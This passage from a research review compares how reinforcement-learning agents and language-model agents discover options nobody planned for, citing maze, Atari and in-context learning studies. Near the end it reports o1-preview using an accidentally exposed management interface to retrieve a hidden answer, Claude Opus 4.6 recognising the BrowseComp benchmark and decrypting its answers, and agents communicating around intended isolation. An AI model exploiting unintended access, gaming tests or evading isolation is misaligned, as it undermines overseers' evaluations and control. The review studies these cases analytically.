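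A learned model of the environment was also not enough. DreamerV2, which trains its policy inside a simulation produced by a neural network, never found the path across the harmless lava. When Balloch made the opposite change, so that safe lava became deadly, a Dreamer agent adapted faster than PPO. Sutton and Barto's Dyna-Q showed the same contrast. WorldCloner, whose model consists of explicit rules, did find the path across the lava, and did so sooner than PPO.

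### Atari games made easier

Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, tested a much wider range of agents on Atari video games. They built HackAtari, which edits a game's memory as it runs to create more than 224 variations across 33 games. They took agents trained on 200 million frames of the original games and ran them, without further training, on the altered versions, most of which should be easier.

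Six of the agents learned directly from the screen. Four used value-based methods (DQN, M-DQN, C51 and i-DQN), and the other two, PPO and IMPALA, learned a policy directly. For comparison, members of the public each practised one game for 10 to 15 minutes, then played the original for another 15 and an altered version for 15. The paper gives inconsistent participant numbers. According to its appendix, 160 people completed the study and 128 remained after exclusions, which removed people who had stopped playing or reported technical problems, among others. The main text gives 128 in one place and 134 in another. Based on the account of the exclusions, 128 is the most likely figure for the results.

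People's scores rose on 13 of the 15 games in the comparison. They fell slightly on BankHeist and more clearly on Ms. Pac-Man, where the change was a different maze. The agents mostly got worse. The researchers measured the change relative to an agent that acts at random:

change = [(new score − new random score) − (old score − old random score)] / |old score − old random score|

On this scale, −100% means the agent does no better than random play on the altered game. IMPALA was the most robust of the six but still lost more than half its score on 10 of the 15 games. The table gives average scores before and after five of the changes.

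| Player | Freeway, cars stopped | Freeway, cars stopped at the edge | Kangaroo, no enemies | Pong, lazy opponent | Boxing, player turned red |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18 → 36 | not tested | 460 → 2,431 | −15 → −12 | −3 → −1 |
| DQN | 27 → 0 | 27 → 6 | 9,669 → 19 | 19 → −15 | 92 → −2 |
| M-DQN | 34 → 0 | 34 → 40 | 13,588 → 81 | 20 → −16 | 95 → −2 |
| C51 | 32 → 0 | 32 → 34 | 7,456 → 6 | 5 → −13 | 77 → −7 |
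| i-DQN | 33 → 0 | 33 → 0 | 14,269 → 15 | 19 → −18 | 96 → −2 |
| PPO | 31 → 8 | 31 → 39 | 13,525 → 0 | 18 → −15 | 99 → −1 |
| IMPALA | 33 → 35 | 33 → 11 | 6,244 → 0 | 9 → 6 | 94 → −3 |

In Freeway, the player guides a chicken across a busy road and scores a point for each crossing. Stopping the cars should make this trivial. In the first arrangement of stopped cars, people's average score doubled, but four of the agents scored almost nothing. Three of the agents that did badly, M-DQN, C51 and PPO, beat their original scores when the cars stopped at the edge of the screen instead, so they were evidently able to cross faster when the road allowed it. They may have learned to wait for nearby cars to pass, which would keep them waiting when a nearby car was stopped. IMPALA did well in the first arrangement but badly with the cars at the edge.

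In Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo climbs towards her joey while monkeys attack her and throw coconuts. She earns points for punching monkeys, collecting fruit and reaching the joey. In a version without monkeys or coconuts, she can walk to the joey safely, but no agent averaged more than 81 points. Removing the monkeys took away one source of points, but the scores imply that the agents also hardly ever collected fruit or reached the joey. Delfosse and colleagues note that agents put fighting enemies ahead of rescuing the joey, so this may be a case of goal misgeneralisation. In this kind of failure, an agent remains capable in a new environment but pursues a different goal from the intended one, usually because the two goals coincided in training.

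In Pong, the computer's paddle normally follows the ball up and down, so an agent can tell roughly where the ball is from the position of its opponent. The "lazy" opponent stays still after returning the ball until the agent has hit it back. This gives the agent an easier opponent but removes the cue, and five of the six agents went from winning to losing heavily. (Researchers call reliance on such a cue "shortcut learning", which has nothing to do with shorter routes.)

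These results show that the agents are brittle, but they are poor evidence that agents ignore new options. An agent that ignores a new option should keep roughly its old score. A collapsed score means the old behaviour has stopped working, which unfamiliar input alone can cause. In Boxing, the clearest case, the change only turned the player's boxer red, which gave the agent nothing new to do, yet PPO's score fell from 99 to −1.

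The human comparison has limits too. After a few minutes of practice, people had far more room to improve than the agents. They averaged 460 points on the original Kangaroo, while PPO averaged 13,525. Every participant also played the original first, so practice may explain part of the improvement, although it is unlikely to explain all of a fivefold increase in 15 minutes.

Changing how the game was represented to the agent solved some of these problems. Delfosse and colleagues also tested agents that receive information about the objects on the screen instead of the raw image. One that received only the outlines of objects scored 96 in Boxing before and after the change of colour. SCoBots, which chooses actions with decision trees, improved from 30 to 41 in Freeway with the cars stopped and from 16 to 17 against the lazy opponent in Pong. But the results also depended on how the agent used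 the object information. Another agent fed the objects' positions and types into an ordinary neural network, and its score fell from 31 to 0 in Freeway and from 19 to −20 in Pong.

In *JAXtari*, Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues (2026) rebuilt Atari games in code that researchers can edit directly and tested PPO agents on 15 of them. Scores fell under most of the changes, including simplifications. Several of the same people worked on both projects, so this is not independent confirmation. The paper also warns that some changes alter the objective, the difficulty or the best strategy, which makes the scores hard to compare. For studying new options, *JAXtari* may be most useful as an experimental tool. Researchers can, for example, move the ladders in Kangaroo and train an agent for 100 million steps in under an hour. They could also seal a route in a game, train many agents without it and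 then open it, as Banino and colleagues did in their maze.

So far, the double E-maze is the only one of these experiments in which a route was sealed throughout training, the weights were frozen and the old route still worked. Two of its three agents ignored the shortcut. Together with the agents that never crossed the harmless lava, this suggests that ignoring a new option is common, though the evidence is too thin to say how common. The grid-cell agent shows that it is not inevitable. Its reward came from the same maze, but its representation of the goal let it apply what it had learned elsewhere to a corridor it had never entered. None of these tests gave an agent an extra action, which would require an agent designed for changing sets of actions.

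## Is the divide between reinforcement learning and language models?

Neither frozen weights nor training by reward can explain why, in the experiments so far, reinforcement-learning agents seemed to ignore new options and language models did not. A deployed language model normally has frozen weights, just like the agents in the mazes, and developers train many language models by reinforcement learning after they have learned to predict text. An agent's ability to evaluate an unfamiliar option during use matters more. Language-model agents often have this ability, as do some reinforcement-learning agents designed to have it.

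### Frozen weights and fixed behaviour

A network with frozen weights always gives the same output for the same input. An agent whose only input is the current observation therefore responds to a given observation the same way every time. But if the input also includes a context that records what has happened so far, as it can for a language-model agent, the agent can act differently on two visits to the same spot without any change to its weights. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (2026), a survey, defines in-context reinforcement learning by this way of adapting. *Sample-Efficient Learning from Agent Experience* (2026) puts language-model agents in the same family because they also reuse their experience through a context or an external memory.

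An agent with memory still acts from habit in the sense that training settled in advance how it would respond to every possible history. But with memory, information about a new option can enter the input and change the decision. One can test whether an agent evaluates a new option by changing what the option does. Suppose the maze agent's new "jump" button carries it to the goal in one version of the maze and into a wall in another. An agent that presses the button equally often in both has not evaluated it. The policy with the masked button fails this test, because it jumps about 0.25% of the time in either case. The grid-cell agent would probably fail it too on its first visit to a new corridor. The test resembles Kenton and colleagues' definition of an agent, but it applies to a frozen policy in use, whereas theirs usually applies to the training process.

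### Describing the actions to the policy

An ordinary policy network has no information about what a fourth button would do. Jain, Szot and Lim (2020), in *Generalization to New Actions in Reinforcement Learning*, gave the policy a list of the available actions A as part of its input, so that it becomes π(a | s, A). Each action a_i comes with an embedding c_i, a list of numbers that summarises what the action does. A network f scores each embedding in the current situation, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

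π(a_i | s, A) = e^{f(c_i, s)} / Σ_j e^{f(c_j, s)}

The same network scores every action, so the list of actions can have any length. Suppose moving forward scores 3 and each turn scores 0. If the jump button's embedding shows that jumping crosses walls, jumping might score 5, and the agent would jump with probability 87%. If the embedding shows that jumping does nothing useful, it might score 0, and the probability would be 4%. This policy can pass the test even though it has never jumped.

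The embeddings come from a separate stage without rewards. For CREATE, a physics puzzle in which the agent places tools to steer a ball to a goal, the researchers launched a test ball at each tool from various positions and angles and recorded 1,024 short trajectories. A neural network, a hierarchical variational autoencoder, compressed all the recordings of each tool into 128 numbers and learned to reconstruct each recording from those numbers and a second code specific to that recording. Accurate reconstruction requires the shared numbers to capture what the recordings have in common, such as the direction in which a conveyor belt pushes. The trained network can compute an embedding for a new tool from recordings of that tool, without changing the network's weights.

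Jain and colleagues tested the method on CREATE, which has 2,111 tools, and on three other tasks: stacking 810 shapes into towers, recommending 10,000 products to simulated users, and crossing a grid world with 1,024 skills of five moves each. They trained each policy on about half of the actions and tested it on others it had never used. In every training episode, the agent could choose only from a random subset of the training actions. Agents that always had the full set did better in training but worse on new actions, because they came to rely on particular training actions.

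On unseen actions, the method beat the alternatives in all six main comparisons. One alternative trained an ordinary policy and replaced its chosen action with the most similar new one. This did well in training but poorly in the test, because two tools can be similar overall and still differ in the way that matters for the puzzle. The main method's success fell gradually as the new tools became less like the training tools. Its performance was still reasonable in CREATE when whole classes of tool, such as fans and conveyor belts, were new, but poor in the stacking task when whole classes of shape were new. In one CREATE puzzle, a policy trained from scratch on the new tools needed about 3 million steps to match what the main method's policy achieved immediately.

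The method helps the agent notice options by listing them all, and judge them by describing each one. But somebody has to try every new tool beforehand and record the results. The policy also carries nothing over from one episode to the next. In one reported failure, an embedding misrepresented a conveyor belt's direction, and an agent with that embedding could make the same mistake in every episode.

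### Letting the policy use its own history

An agent that remembers its earlier attempts can find out about an option by trying it. Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016), in *RL²*, trained an agent to do this with a recurrent network, which updates a set of numbers called a hidden state at every step. The network receives the agent's last action and the resulting reward along with each observation. During training, the agent plays several episodes in the same maze, then moves to another. The hidden state carries over between episodes and resets when the maze changes. A standard algorithm slowly adjusts the network's weights to increase the total reward over all the episodes in a maze. As *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, this gives the agent an implicit reason to explore quickly, because an early discovery helps in every later episode.

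A calculation shows how much difference this makes. Suppose a door stands at the end of a side passage. Checking it costs 0.20 points if it is closed, and going through saves 0.30 if it is open. The door is open in a fraction p of the training mazes, and it stays open or closed for all n episodes in a maze. An agent with memory has to check only once, so checking pays on average when

0.30np > 0.20(1 − p), or p > 0.20 / (0.30n + 0.20)

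With one episode, the door must be open in more than 40% of mazes to be worth checking, but with ten episodes that threshold falls to 6.25%. An agent without memory would have to repeat the check in every episode, so its threshold stays at 40%. If the door is never open in training, p is zero and checking is never worthwhile, however many episodes the agent has. Memory alone therefore doesn't guarantee that an agent will investigate a new option, and all three agents in the double E-maze had some memory.

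Duan and colleagues trained an agent on 1,000 small mazes seen from a first-person view, with two episodes in each, and tested it on 1,000 others. Its successful searches took 52.4 steps on average in the first episode and 39.1 in the second. In 91.7% of the mazes, the second route was as short as the first or shorter. With five episodes per maze, the last three averaged between 42.6 and 43.9 steps, so the agent kept most of its improvement but made no further progress. Sometimes it searched again for a target it had already found. These numbers come from the best of several training runs, which varied greatly.

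Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, replaced the outer reinforcement learning with imitation. They recorded the whole training histories of ordinary agents on many separate tasks, from the first clumsy attempts to eventual success, then trained a transformer to predict each action from the history before it. The training loss is

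L(θ) = −Σ log P_θ(a_t | h_{t−1}, o_t)

where h_{t−1} is the history of observations, actions and rewards, and the sum runs over all steps and tasks. Because behaviour improves over the course of each history, the transformer can predict well only if it learns how the improvement goes. On a new task, it then produces its own history and improves on it with frozen weights.

In one test, the agent has to find an invisible key and then an invisible door in a room of 81 squares. There are 81 × 81 = 6,561 versions of this task, and fewer than 2,000 appeared in training, but the agent became nearly optimal on mostly unseen versions. A second transformer, with the same design and also with frozen weights, imitated only the behaviour of fully trained experts, and in most of the tests it failed to explore or learn. The difference between the two was that only the first one's training data showed an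 agent learning.

This kind of adaptation still depends on the range of training tasks. Ma, Zheng and Xiao (2026), in *Scalable In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Recurrent Algorithm Distillation*, show that a perfectly trained model of this type follows the rule

π(a | x) = Σ_M P(M | x) P(a | x, M)

where x is the history so far, including the current observation, and M runs over the possible training tasks. The model weighs each task by its probability given the history, then acts as the original learning algorithm would act in that task. If the maze door was locked in every training task, a history in which the agent walks through it has probability zero under all of them, and P(M | x) is undefined. The rule then places no constraint on what the agent does next. A real network will still do something, but that depends on how it generalises.

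### One task, several attempts

DeepMind's Adaptive Agent (AdA) applied the approach of *RL²* on a far larger scale. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) describes training a transformer by reinforcement learning in simulated 3D worlds, with a pool of 25 billion tasks for the single-player version. Many tasks have hidden rules about what happens when two objects meet. The agent gets several attempts at each task and keeps its memory when the world resets between them.

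In a test task called "Wrong pair disappears", the agent has to hold a black cube, and there is none in the world at the start. One hidden rule creates the cube from the right combination of objects. Another destroys the objects needed to make it. A typical series of attempts might go as follows:

1. The agent brings objects together in different combinations. It happens on the wrong pair, the objects vanish, and it can earn no reward on this attempt.
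2. The world resets and the objects return. The agent has the failure in its memory, so it can try a different pair. This time the black cube appears and the agent picks it up.
3. On later attempts, the agent goes to the right objects sooner and wastes less time combining them.

When AdA had eight attempts, its score on the last one was close to that of a version whose weights the researchers had trained further on the test tasks. More attempts improved AdA's final score on over 80% of 1,000 computer-generated test tasks. On 30 hand-designed tasks, it also improved about as quickly as human players. One of these tasks resembles the maze with the open door, because a hidden rule offers a faster way to make an object than the rules the agent can see. The main comparison gives only the median for all 30 tasks, so it doesn't show whether AdA found the faster way.

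A more informative case is "Spacer tool", a task that people could solve and AdA could not. The agent has to bring two objects together, but lifting or touching either one destroys it, so the solution is to push them with a third object. Using a tool this way is extremely rare in AdA's training worlds. AdA had seen a huge variety of rules for combining objects and could work out new ones, but it failed when the solution required an unusual kind of behaviour.

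AdA also did not explore more when it had more attempts. Its input included the number of attempts, yet its first-attempt scores were the same whether it had one or eight. The calculation about the side passage suggests that some early sacrifice should be worthwhile when more attempts remain. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* proposes that sacrificing early reward may not have been worthwhile in these tasks, or that the training may have discouraged it by counting rewards from every attempt and giving less weight to later ones.

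### When the set of actions changes

None of these agents with memory could accept an extra action. Algorithm Distillation (Laskin and colleagues) has one output per action, and its performance drops even if the actions only swap places. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Variable Action Spaces* (Sinii, Nikulin and colleagues, 2023) removed the fixed outputs. Its version, Headless-AD, labels each action with a random list of numbers and begins the context with the labels of all available actions. The network also outputs a list of numbers, and the program is most likely to choose the action whose label is most similar. The labels change at every training step and contain no information about what the actions do, so the agent has to learn this from its history.

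In a grid world where each action was a sequence of three moves, Sinii and colleagues trained the agent on 50 of the 125 possible actions. It performed about as well with the other 75, and with all 125 together, as with the original 50. Its average success rate across all the action sets was 87%. They also tested it on bandit problems, in which the agent repeatedly chooses among "arms" that give rewards with different, unknown probabilities. The agent had trained with at most 20 arms. With 50, it scored 1.02 on a scale where random choice scores 0 and Thompson sampling, a standard algorithm for such problems, scores 1. Without the opening list of labels, it scored 0.55.

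In another variation, training the network with a different loss function sharply reduced exploration. The agent tried only 2.4 arms on average instead of 19.3 and settled on mediocre ones, even though it still had a memory and a list of every option.

The policy of Jain and colleagues can use a description to reject a bad option without trying it, while Headless-AD can work with uninformative labels but has to learn by experiment which options are bad. Sinii and colleagues warn that their agent, Headless-AD, might take harmful actions before it learns to avoid them. In *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Moeini, Kwon and colleagues (2025) trained agents to adapt while keeping their total cost within a budget set by the user. The agents act more boldly when the budget is larger. This method seems better suited to limiting small costs that add up than to avoiding an option whose first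 use would be disastrous.

### In-context reinforcement learning in 2025 and 2026

Much of the early work used small rooms and bandits. But *Vintix II* (Polubarov, Lyubaykin and colleagues, 2026) trained a single model with 928 million parameters on 209 tasks from ten domains, including robot control, driving and the heating and cooling of buildings, and held back another 46 tasks for testing. A score of 0% means random behaviour, and 100% matches the specialised agents that produced the demonstrations. With up to 2,500 steps of demonstration in its context, the model scored 102% on the unseen driving tasks, 92% and 78% on two sets of building-energy tasks, and 100% on a set of control problems.

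Starting with an empty context more closely resembles meeting a new option, because nobody shows the agent what to do. With an empty context, the model did about as well as with demonstrations in eight of the ten domains, but worse in the other two, which involved robot manipulation. Polubarov and colleagues conclude that such models are good at exploiting information in their context but still limited at exploring. The model also needs a separate input and output network for each format of observations and actions, so it cannot move to an entirely new format.

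An agent can also forget an option it has already found. Ma and colleagues tested this on bandit problems by inserting irrelevant steps between two rounds of 50 choices. A model with a short context lost its record of the first round and had to explore again. A version that compressed old experience into a small long-term memory kept the information it needed. It was trained with interruptions of 50 steps and still performed well with 100 and 200. A model with a long, uncompressed context became much worse at those longer interruptions.

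Reinforcement learning with a narrow range of actions may weaken an agent's ability to adapt. In *Training One Model to Master Cross-Level Agentic Actions via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), an agent limited to one kind of action succeeded on 96.2% of familiar item-crafting tasks but did much worse on unfamiliar tasks. An agent that could choose between several kinds of action fell only from 83.7% on familiar crafting tasks to 78.8% on unfamiliar ones. However, its average across all task types fell from 68.8% to 49.1%, so a wider range of actions helped only partly. These tests changed the tasks but not the available actions, so they are only indirect evidence of how agents respond to new options.

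### Planning with a model of the world

A planner can judge an option it has never tried and nobody has evaluated for it. It uses a model to predict the outcome of each course of action, then chooses the one with the highest predicted total reward. It can value the short route through the maze correctly only if its model represents the door as open, predicts that moving forward takes the agent through, and includes the corridor beyond. Dyna-Q never found the shortcut because its model still had a barrier there.

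The planner also has to consider the right sequence of actions. With three actions, there are 3^10 = 59,049 sequences of ten steps, which a computer can check one by one. There are about 1.2 × 10^19 sequences of forty steps, so for longer routes the planner has to select which ones to examine, and it may leave out unusual ones. Like a value network, the planner tends to pick options whose value it overestimates.

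The model's weights can stay frozen if what it has learned is general enough. A network that has learned that agents can walk through open doors can apply this to a door that has just opened, as long as it can see the door, whereas Dyna-Q's model only records past results. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) argues for this kind of reusable knowledge of objects, physical dynamics and the consequences of actions, instead of a separate model for every environment.

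Some recent models can also predict the results of combinations of actions that were absent from their training. *UniAction* (2026) presents a model that generates video of an action's results. Each training example contained only one form of action, such as a force on an object, a camera movement, or the pose of a hand or robot. All the forms share one representation, so the researchers could combine them without more training, as they show in three long videos. This would let a planner at least consider a new combination. However, the videos are only examples, and a planner needs accurate predictions, while even a convincing video can be wrong about what would happen.

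### What each kind of agent can do

A language-model agent draws on all three methods. Its list of tools works like the action descriptions used by Jain and colleagues, its context holds its history, and it can write out what it expects to happen before it acts. It also doesn't need recordings made specially for each new tool, because it can read the instructions. The table compares what four kinds of agent with frozen weights can do by design, which may differ from what they usually do.

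| Agent | Notice a new option | Judge it worthwhile | Take it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memoryless policy | If the option changes the current observation and the network responds to the change | Only through resemblance to situations in training, unless the input describes each action | If trained habit favours it; an extra action needs its own output or a description |
| Policy with memory | Also through unexpected results of its own actions, as long as they stay in memory | By trying it and comparing rewards, if training encouraged such experiments | By repeating what worked; most designs cannot accept an extra action |
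| Planner | If the model represents the option and the search includes it | By predicting the result before trying it, with any errors in the model | If it has the highest predicted value and the agent can carry out the plan |
| Language-model agent | If the option appears in the text it reads, such as a list of tools or the output of a command | By reading about it, reasoning about the result or trying it | By writing a command that the surrounding program will run |

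## How does a language-model agent find an option nobody planned for?

A language-model agent acts by writing, so it can take an option its designers never listed. What it learned from text during training helps it choose commands that are likely to be useful from the countless ones it could write.

### Writing an action instead of picking one

Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, write the set of actions open to such an agent as

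A_agent = A_text ∪ A_action

A_text covers text that doesn't change the model's environment, such as its reasoning. A_action covers output that the surrounding program carries out, such as a web search or an edit to a file. One of these actions can be a sequence of simpler ones.

Earlier agents could often call only a fixed list of functions. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a 2026 review of agent designs, describes a shift towards agents that write executable code, which suits models trained on a lot of code. When an agent has a command line, installing a program gives it a new option, which it can use by typing the program's name. The network doesn't need an extra output for this, unlike the maze policy, which needs one for its fourth button.

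This freedom would be useless to an agent that explored at random. A model builds its commands from tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens gives 100,000^20, or 10^100, possible strings of twenty tokens, and nearly all of them are gibberish.

Pretraining, the stage in which the model learns to predict text, changes the odds. The probability of a command is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the context and the tokens before it:

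P(command | context) = Π_k P(token_k | context, token_1, …, token_{k−1})

If the model chose tokens at random, each factor would be 1/100,000. If the context makes the command a natural continuation and each factor is 0.9, a twenty-token command has probability 0.9^20, or about 12%. The model would write it about once in eight tries, even if it had never been rewarded for doing so.

The context can have this effect because people have written so much about computers. Manuals, forum answers and source code explain what files, tools and services are for. A model trained on them can guess that a README file it has never seen describes a project, or that a crashed program may have left a log.

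A language-model agent's guesses get worse in environments unlike anything in its training text. *Why Do LLM Agents Fail in Exploring New Environments?* (2025) reports a sharp drop in performance in such environments. In the puzzle games Sokoban, FrozenLake and Sudoku, the model was worse than random guessing at predicting descriptions of the game's state. *Test-Time Adaptation for LLM Agents via Environment Interaction* (2025) tested having the agent first probe an environment to learn how it works. Probing mattered most in complex settings where knowledge from pretraining failed.

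### The open door in words

Suppose a language-model agent has already walked the long route through the maze, and its context includes a note that this took forty steps and earned 0.60 points. Somebody unlocks the door. The agent's next observation includes the sentence "The door to the north is open", and it might proceed as follows:

1. It connects the sentence with what it knows. The goal is to the north, and open doors usually lead somewhere.
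2. It writes out two plans. The long route is certain to work. The door could save thirty steps, or it could lead to a dead end that wastes ten steps there and back.
3. It decides that the door is worth a try and goes through.
4. It reads the next observation. If the corridor ends in a wall, that fact stays in the context, and the agent returns to the long route.

If q is the probability that the door leads to the goal, trying it is worthwhile on average when

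0.90q + 0.50(1 − q) > 0.60, or q > 0.25

A model can choose the door without doing this calculation explicitly, as long as it judges that the door has a reasonable chance of leading to the goal. It can make that judgment before it has received any reward for using the door. The value-based learner described earlier would need about 300 visits to learn the door's value, and deep networks can need millions of steps to master new options. The language model can skip most of these trials because it was trained on what people wrote after trying a great many doors themselves.

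The agent should also pass the earlier test of whether it evaluates an option. If a sign on the door read "broom cupboard", q would be much lower, and the agent should take the long way round without any change to its weights.

*Multi-Agent Path Finding via Offline RL and LLM Collaboration* (2025) makes a similar comparison in grid worlds where an agent's goal moves partway through an episode. In two examples, a trained policy searched around the old goal before heading for the new one. When OpenAI's language model GPT-4o helped choose the moves for five steps after the change, the agent went straight to the new goal. However, a moved goal is not a new option, and two examples are too few to show how often this would happen.

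The maze example makes the task easier for the language model by displaying the crucial sentence prominently. In practice, that sentence might be one of several hundred lines of output. The long route also still works, so the agent has no pressing reason to reconsider. Engländer and colleagues found that agents often ignore useful options they have come across, although one model used them more when it reasoned for longer.

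### When the usual route fails

A failed plan gives the agent a stronger reason to look for alternatives. Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *When Successful Strategies Fail*, studied this with command-line tasks. Their software identified an assumption that a successful run depended on, then changed the environment to make that assumption false. For example, it might make the folder where the agent had been saving its results read-only. The instructions and scoring stayed the same, and the task was still solvable. In the terms used for the grid worlds, these changes are barriers, whereas an opened door is a shortcut.

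On one set of 140 tasks, the average success rate of seven models fell from 84.1% to 53.4%. The researchers had another language model label how far each agent got in dealing with the change:

| Model | Recognised the change | Diagnosed it | Revised its strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80.6% | 78.5% | 77.5% |
| Grok-4.20 | 80.0% | 55.3% | 47.1% |

GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 recognised the change equally often, but GPT-5.5 then revised its strategy in about 96% of cases and Grok-4.20 in about 59%. Models that adapted poorly were more likely to repeat the approach that had just failed. When the instructions disclosed the change in advance, the models recovered 72% of their lost performance on average, so much of the difficulty seems to be working out what has changed.

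More reasoning usually helped. GPT-5.4-mini solved 41.5% of the altered tasks at its lowest reasoning setting and 61.9% at its highest. But Kimi-2.6 did best at a medium setting.

Training on ordinary tasks can make an agent much better at its usual route while leaving it poor at finding another. Singh and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, by reinforcement learning on unaltered tasks. Its success rate rose from 36.3% to 56.9% on the original versions of the test tasks, but only from 7.1% to 11.1% on the altered versions. When half of the training tasks were altered, the model reached 29.5% on the altered test tasks.

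### What the agent keeps from earlier attempts

In *Learn2Play Bench*, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026) measured how much agents gain from keeping earlier attempts in context. They invented 20 text games with hidden and often perverse rules, so that knowledge from pretraining would help little. In one game, stealing a colleague's lunch leads to promotion and hard work does not. Agents played each game five or ten times, and the researchers compared their scores in the first few episodes with those in the last few. When complete records of past episodes stayed in context, Kimi K3 improved by 16.9 points and Claude Opus 5 by 11.4. When agents started each episode without these records, Kimi K3 improved by 0.3 points and Claude Opus 5 got worse by 5.1.

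Experience can also lead an agent to rule out an option that would work. In a game about combining ingredients to make gems, one agent used a method that rewrites its instructions after every episode. After a single combination failed, the new instructions ruled out many others, including one that would have worked. Another agent failed several times, concluded that more valuable gems were impossible and went back to the recipes it knew. Dyna-Q's pessimistic model had much the same effect in the shortcut maze.

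People varied their approach more than the agents did. The best human record in each game averaged 84.3 points, compared with 81.8 for the best agent. This comparison favours people because it uses only the best of 21 to 30 players for each game. The top five players averaged 75.1.

It is less clear what a model learns from a record of its attempts. Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Is Enough*, showed models their previous answers with a numerical reward for each. The answers improved as the record grew, and performance dropped when the rewards were missing. Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, got a different result with six small and mid-sized models. Showing past attempts improved results in 147 of 360 pairings of a model with a coding problem. The true rewards worked better than both random and reversed ones in only 14 of these pairings.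 Scrambled attempts helped about as much as real ones.

An agent that does better on its tenth attempt may therefore not have understood why the first nine failed. Kwon and colleagues' explanation fits the invented games less well, because an agent can hardly do well in them without learning the rules from the feedback. The explanation may also apply less to larger models, which they did not test.

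### An exercise that failed to start

One of the best-known examples of an unplanned solution comes from the September 2024 edition of the *OpenAI o1 System Card*, a report on the safety tests of a new model (OpenAI, 2024). In one exercise, o1-preview, an early model trained to reason at length before answering, had to break into a practice computer system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The practice system had never started because of a bug in the test set-up, so the intended solution was impossible.

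The model tried to connect and failed. While looking for the cause, it found a management interface that the testers had left open by mistake. It used the interface to identify the broken system and briefly tried to diagnose it. When it could not fix the problem, it got the answer through the interface.

The model looked for a cause when the connection failed, then found another way to use the access it had discovered after the repair failed too. The management software was in common use, so the model had probably learned about it in pretraining.

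OpenAI calls the behaviour benign and within the range of troubleshooting it expects from the model. It also sees elements of instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals tend to seek the same means, such as resources. The model had gained access to the machine running the test, although OpenAI notes that the security of its systems did not depend on keeping the model off that machine.

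This was one attempt, by a version of the model without all the safety training of the released one. OpenAI used more than a hundred challenges and allowed 12 attempts at each, or over 1,200 attempts per version. It reports that better reasoning led to more "reward hacking", its term for finding an easier way to reach the goal when a task is underspecified or broken. It doesn't report how often this happened.

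According to a footnote on the contest results, most of the solutions that o1-preview and the smaller o1-mini found were shortcuts the organisers had not foreseen. The organisers meant one challenge to require an advanced programming technique, but a simple one was enough. The intended solution was available here, although the models may not have been able to carry it out. In the hardest contests, o1-preview solved only 2.5% of the challenges.

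OpenAI (2024) reports in the December edition of the card that it did not see this reward hacking in the cybersecurity tests of the finished o1. The model may have changed, or the practice systems may all have started properly, in which case o1 never faced the situation that prompted o1-preview to look for another way.

### A test that the model recognised

A more recent example comes from BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that on two of the questions, its model Claude Opus 4.6 had worked out that it was taking a test, identified the test, and decrypted the answers, which were available online.

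The news site The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 saw through an AI test, cracked the encryption* describes how this happened. In one of the two cases, the model processed about 30 million tokens in an ordinary search across dozens of websites and twelve languages. After hundreds of failed searches, it began to analyze the question itself, whose oddly specific wording suggested an exam or a benchmark, a standard test for AI systems. It went through candidate benchmarks, ruled out one after checking 122 of its questions, and settled on BrowseComp. It confirmed the recovered answer with a normal web search in this case, but submitted the answer directly in the other.

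The model tried the same approach on 16 other questions but failed because of technical obstacles. In four cases, it stopped searching for the answer entirely, looked for the benchmark instead, and never gave a usable answer. Anthropic does not consider any of this an alignment failure, since nobody had restricted how the model could search.

The Decoder gives the rate of such cases as 0.24% for a single agent and 0.87% for several agents working together. A correction dated 6 March in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model lists 3 newly flagged "unintended solutions" in the single-agent test and 11 in the multi-agent test, which match those rates when divided by 1,266. The rates therefore include every unintended solution that the improved check flagged, even those where the model may simply have come across a leaked answer. The model identified the test and recovered the answers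 in only two cases, or 0.16%.

Several agents may find more leaks because they search more widely. In the multi-agent set-up, one agent divides up the work and the others search, each with its own context. The best single-agent set-up had a limit of 10 million tokens, a third of what the system processed in the long search. But the counts are small enough that, if unintended solutions were equally likely in both set-ups, a split at least as uneven as 11 to 3 would occur by chance about 6% of the time.

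Anthropic also reran the 11 multi-agent problems with the leaks blocked, and the system still got 8 right. So it could solve most of them legitimately.

### How much the cases can show

The research non-profit METR describes a July 2026 OpenAI test in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, many of them with tasks that were impossible by mistake. It had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them found an unplanned way to communicate through shared infrastructure.

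Together with the two earlier cases, this shows that language-model agents can find and use options that nobody planned for, though training may already have rewarded similar behaviour. The cases are much weaker evidence about the open door in the maze, where the old route still works, because in most of them the agents looked for another way only after the intended one had failed or seemed hopeless. The unforeseen contest solutions are a partial exception.

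The cases also provide little evidence of how often agents do this. Developers publish them because they are striking, and the o1-preview example doesn't include how many exercises were broken or what the model did in the others. Even for BrowseComp, the rate depends on the denominator. The model tried to identify the test and recover its answers on 18 questions, or 1.4% of the total. But the multi-agent system answered 86.6% of the questions correctly and got about 170 wrong. If all 18 attempts came from that run and occurred mainly on questions where ordinary search was failing, the rate among such questions could be closer to 10%.

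## How often do language-model agents pass over an option they could use?

To measure how often agents pass over an option, researchers have to put the same kind of option in many tasks and count the runs in which the agent doesn't use it. Engländer and colleagues put complete solutions in the tasks. In one set of tasks, agents came across the solution in about 80% of runs and used it in 37% to 50%. In another, they came across it in over 90% of runs and almost never used it.

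### Solutions left where agents would see them

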